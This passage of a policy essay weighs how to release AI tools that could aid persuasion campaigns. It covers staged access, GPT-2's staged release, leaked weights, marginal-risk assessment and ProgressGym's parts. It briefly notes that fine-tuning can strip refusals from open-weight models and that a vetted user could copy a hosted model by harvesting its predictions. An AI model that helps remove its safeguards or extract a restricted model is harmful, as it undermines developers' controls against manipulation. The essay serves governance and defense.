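If nobody filed a report, it would still be hard to know why. Perhaps nobody had misused the files, nobody had noticed the misuse, or the people who noticed did not trust the channel. An occasional test report from an outside researcher would at least show whether anyone was reading the inbox.

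### Whether exposure deters misuse

The threat of exposure deters someone only if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. A consultancy that would gain $1 million from a covert campaign and lose $5 million if caught has a financial reason to refrain only when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. That chance may be much lower if the consultancy runs its model offline.

Cambridge Analytica's collapse gives other consultancies some reason to be careful. An anonymous operator has less to lose, and a state contractor may lose nothing if its government approves of the work. A pledge would also deter a firm with many employees more than it would a lone operator, because each employee is a possible witness.

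Exposure usually comes too late for the people a campaign has already influenced. In the autocomplete experiments, even an immediate explanation did not undo the influence. A newspaper report four years later would presumably do even less, and many of those affected would never read it.

Publishing sooner also risks a false accusation, which could ruin a historian who had used the models innocently. The team would need to examine the evidence and hear from the accused before naming anyone. It could meanwhile pass urgent evidence to a regulator or to the platform that carried the campaign, either of which might be able to act before the public knew.

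## What staged access can prevent

Staged access means releasing a tool in steps or tiers and granting wider or deeper access after checks. Unlike a licence or a promise to expose misuse, it can stop people from getting a tool at all. But it works only while the developer controls every copy. ProgressGym's files are already public, so it is too late to stage that release.

### From private use to open weights

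*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems only the developer can use to ones anyone can download in full. The table adapts this range and distinguishes researchers who use a tool on the provider's computers from those who receive their own copy.

| Form of access | What the provider can see | What it can limit | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
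| Private use | What its own staff do | Which staff use the tool, and for what | It can shut the tool down |
| Hosted service | Accounts, requests and answers | Who joins, how much they use it and what it will answer | It can close accounts or withdraw the tool |
| Vetted researchers, hosted copy | The same, plus their identity and plans | Which projects get access | It can end a project's access |
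| Vetted researchers, own copy | Who received a copy | Only what they agree to in writing | It can ask for the copy back, but can't check that none remain |
| Delayed release | Whatever the earlier form of access shows | The date and who gets in early | It can cancel at any time before the release |
| Open weights | Roughly how many people download the original | Very little beyond licence terms | It can remove its own page, but not other people's copies |

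Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off the influence campaigns described earlier because the operators were using hosted models. Even then, a provider has to guess the purpose of the requests it sees. Someone who asks for ten arguments against eating meat may be a campaigner posing as a friend or a student preparing for a debate. Closing an account also doesn't take back the messages already produced with it.

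Publishing the weights gives up nearly all of this control, because every download creates another complete copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can work with hosting sites to stop further downloads but can't revoke the copies people already have, which they can share directly. Further training can also remove any refusals the developer built into the model.

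Companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models their customers run and could help with monitoring. But a careful propagandist would run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor its use.

Giving weights only to approved people is a compromise that breaks down easily. In 2023, Meta asked researchers to fill in a form and accept a non-commercial licence before downloading its first Llama model, and the weights soon leaked. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers such restrictions useful because they make sharing harder, but they can't reliably stop a tool that many people want from spreading.

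### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It published them one at a time over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI did in the meantime.

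At each stage, OpenAI released a model's weights and could not take them back. If criminals had started using the smallest version, OpenAI could only have held back the next one. But four outside research groups studied the larger versions early, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

Researchers at Cornell University used three of the versions to continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. The second-smallest version scored about 66%, and the two largest about 75%, similar to real articles. A follow-up without human selection found only a small difference between the two largest, so withholding the largest probably prevented little.

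A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the model quickly learned to produce text reflecting each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing by mistake. So if it flagged even 1 or 2% of a network's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect the network was using a language model.

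OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Some people discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The company couldn't observe skilled state-backed groups this way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It concluded that staging would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills and resources.

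It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. Spammers might have ignored GPT-2 even if OpenAI had published every version in February, and no comparable model was released all at once to test this. The delay did give researchers time to work on detection, and OpenAI's detector eventually recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy.

The delay could last only until someone else built a similar model. A student in Munich built one but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs in August. OpenAI had largely been unable to learn how far along such projects were. A developer that delays a release therefore needs to know what its rivals are doing, or it may keep a tool from honest researchers after everyone else can get an equivalent.

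Choosing the early users caused problems too. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and every extra partner made a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once and then giving them access to several models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that researchers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Such a board would be especially useful for a tool that models moral change, because a developer might otherwise favour researchers who share its values.

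Also, a developer will delay a release because of persuasion only if it considers persuasion a danger, and the company risk frameworks described earlier differ on whether it is.

### Access to simulated people

Park and colleagues divided the material from their interview-based simulations into three tiers. Anyone can download the overall results and the code, including the AI interviewer. Researchers can apply to use the participants' survey answers for academic work, with identifying details removed. The team has not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and says nobody will use them commercially.

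The team designed these tiers to protect participants' privacy. They also stop a political consultancy from downloading the simulated people and testing messages on them. But the middle tier gives approved researchers much of what the team withheld, because simulations based on survey answers were about as accurate as those based on interviews.

An outsider could also use the public code to interview new people. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so paying 1,000 people at that rate would cost $60,000, plus recruitment and computing. Shorter interviews might be enough, since the simulations' accuracy on survey questions fell by only 2.3 percentage points when the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript. The restrictions protect the original participants well but would only slow down a well-funded campaign.

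Private organisations are already building similar tools. Three of the study's researchers cofounded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. The polling company Gallup has built simulated people from interviews, begun in fall 2025, with about 1,000 members of its panel. These could be used to test how different groups might react to something new before paying for a full survey. Gallup says it will consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them, but it would make that decision itself, and an academic team's access rules have no effect on it.

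### What research reviewers ask

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers, which includes a question about their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. ProgressGym's ethics statement says that its authors had read the conference's ethical guidelines, but it describes none of these safeguards.

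In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) answered that the question did not apply because their paper "poses no such risks". Their benchmark tests whether a language model can work out what someone really cares about. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of them happen to be family doctors. The model must then predict whether the patient would prefer a specialist who explains well or a family doctor who doesn't. In such tests, nine models followed the deeper value (in this example, thorough explanation) only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

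The checklist answer is reasonable for the dataset itself, which consists of invented choices and can't persuade anyone. But a system that learned to do well on this test would be better at finding out what people value, which could help a manipulator as well as a doctor's assistant. Authors decide for themselves whether their release is risky, and they can complete the checklist with a one-line answer. A short explanation of what the release would add for someone with bad intentions would be more useful to reviewers.

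### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. If a campaign could mislead 10,000 people with existing tools and 10,500 with a new one, the marginal risk is 500 people. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the tool and how.
2. Estimate how much harm of this kind already happens without it.
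3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the tool would add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of open models and found six of the analyses incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of disinformation by Micah Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that propagandists wanted more material or that the material would work. It also left out the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger than the cost of writing. Most of the campaigns described earlier reached few people, which supports this view.

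The method doesn't always support release. Researchers who applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent found that open models added considerable risk, because users could adapt them to depict a particular person and the results were hard to control.

Comparing each new tool only with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each make campaigns 5% more effective than the last, together they make them 63% more effective, though each step looks minor. Reviewers should therefore also compare a new tool with what was available several years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues add that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

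### ProgressGym, part by part

| Part | What people already had | What ProgressGym adds | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text archive | The source texts, free from four public collections | Cleaning and modern English | Very low |
| Historical models | Llama 3 and the texts | Ready-made imitations of nine centuries | Low |
| Extrapolation algorithm | Textbook methods for extending a curve | A short program that applies them to moral preferences | Very low |
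| Other code | Standard training tools | A working setup with a goal that users can change | Low without data on how people respond |

Withholding the text archive would inconvenience historians but hardly affect a propagandist. The historical models took more work to build, but anyone with the texts and enough computing power could train similar ones. A model of the 17th century would also be little help in predicting how a voter would react to an advert today.

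Restricting the algorithm would be pointless once the paper was published. Qiu and colleagues needed fewer than 20 lines of essential code to extrapolate preferences, and the paper gives the formula, so a competent programmer could rewrite the code in an afternoon.

ProgressGym lacks a good model of how living people respond to messages. Its code could become more dangerous if someone connected it to one, so restricting such models, whoever builds them, would do more good than restricting the code.

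### A model that predicts how groups respond

Suppose a research team runs thousands of persuasion experiments and trains a model on the results. A user types in a message and chooses a group, such as young people in rural areas, and the model predicts how far the message would move that group's views on refugees. A political party, a consultancy or a foreign government could privately test thousands of messages on the model and send only those predicted to shift views the most.

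Campaigns already test messages with surveys, and a large platform can test them on its own users. The new model would do this faster and more cheaply, and would leave less evidence. If a campaign's average message moved a group by 1 point and the best of 50 moved it by 2, a model that reliably picked the best would double the campaign's effect without reaching more people. The model would only need to predict which message would have the largest effect, not the exact size of that effect.

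No current system is known to do this reliably. Park and colleagues could use their simulations to distinguish large effects from small ones, but choosing between two similar messages on the same subject is harder. The marginal risk could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than the combined risk of all of ProgressGym's parts, and the team would have to measure it before deciding on a release.

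A fair test would use new participants to compare messages chosen using the model with messages chosen using an ordinary survey of the same cost. If both sets worked equally well, there would be little reason to restrict the model. If the messages chosen using the model worked much better, the team could publish its methods and accuracy but keep the weights and the response data on its own computers. Vetted researchers could then submit messages, and the team could log their requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a search for the message that most increases hostility to a religious minority.

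An approved user might still try to copy the model by collecting its predictions. If a useful copy required predictions for 5,000 messages, a limit of 50 messages a week would mean collecting them took nearly two years. This would give the team time to notice, but several users working together could collect them faster.

### The case for openness

Secrecy makes scientific claims harder to check. If a company announced that its model could predict moral change, outsiders would want to repeat its tests, and they might find that the model did no better than a trend line. Tests on hosted models are hard to repeat because companies regularly retire or change the models. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-4o distorted people's opinions in different ways.

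Openness can also help defenders. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian call on leading developers to publish a small version of each new model one to three months after releasing the original. They cite experiments in which fixes found in small models also worked in larger ones, and estimate that each small version would cost under $100,000.

However, small models aren't necessarily safe when the risk is persuasion. The proposal would allow versions up to 5% of the original's size, or 50 billion parameters for a trillion-parameter model. That is about six times the size of the small model that was highly persuasive in the *Levers* experiments when it had help choosing its replies.

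Defenders don't always need the weights either. In May 2019, OpenAI published text samples from all four versions of GPT-2, months before it released the two largest models, so that others could start building detectors. The team in the example above could publish some of its model's predictions so that teachers or journalists could warn people about the messages most likely to work on them.

The strongest argument for openness is that restricted access concentrates power. The provider decides whose purposes are acceptable, and Solaiman warns that a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, already have too much influence over AI. If only one company knew how to shift people's values, nobody else could tell whether it was doing so. Publishing the model would let outsiders look for signs of this, but it wouldn't give them the company's audience. It would also give the same knowledge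 to every government that controls its country's schools and broadcasters. Giving independent researchers in several countries full access to a hosted copy, with a right to publish that the company can't veto, would allow much of the same scrutiny with less risk.
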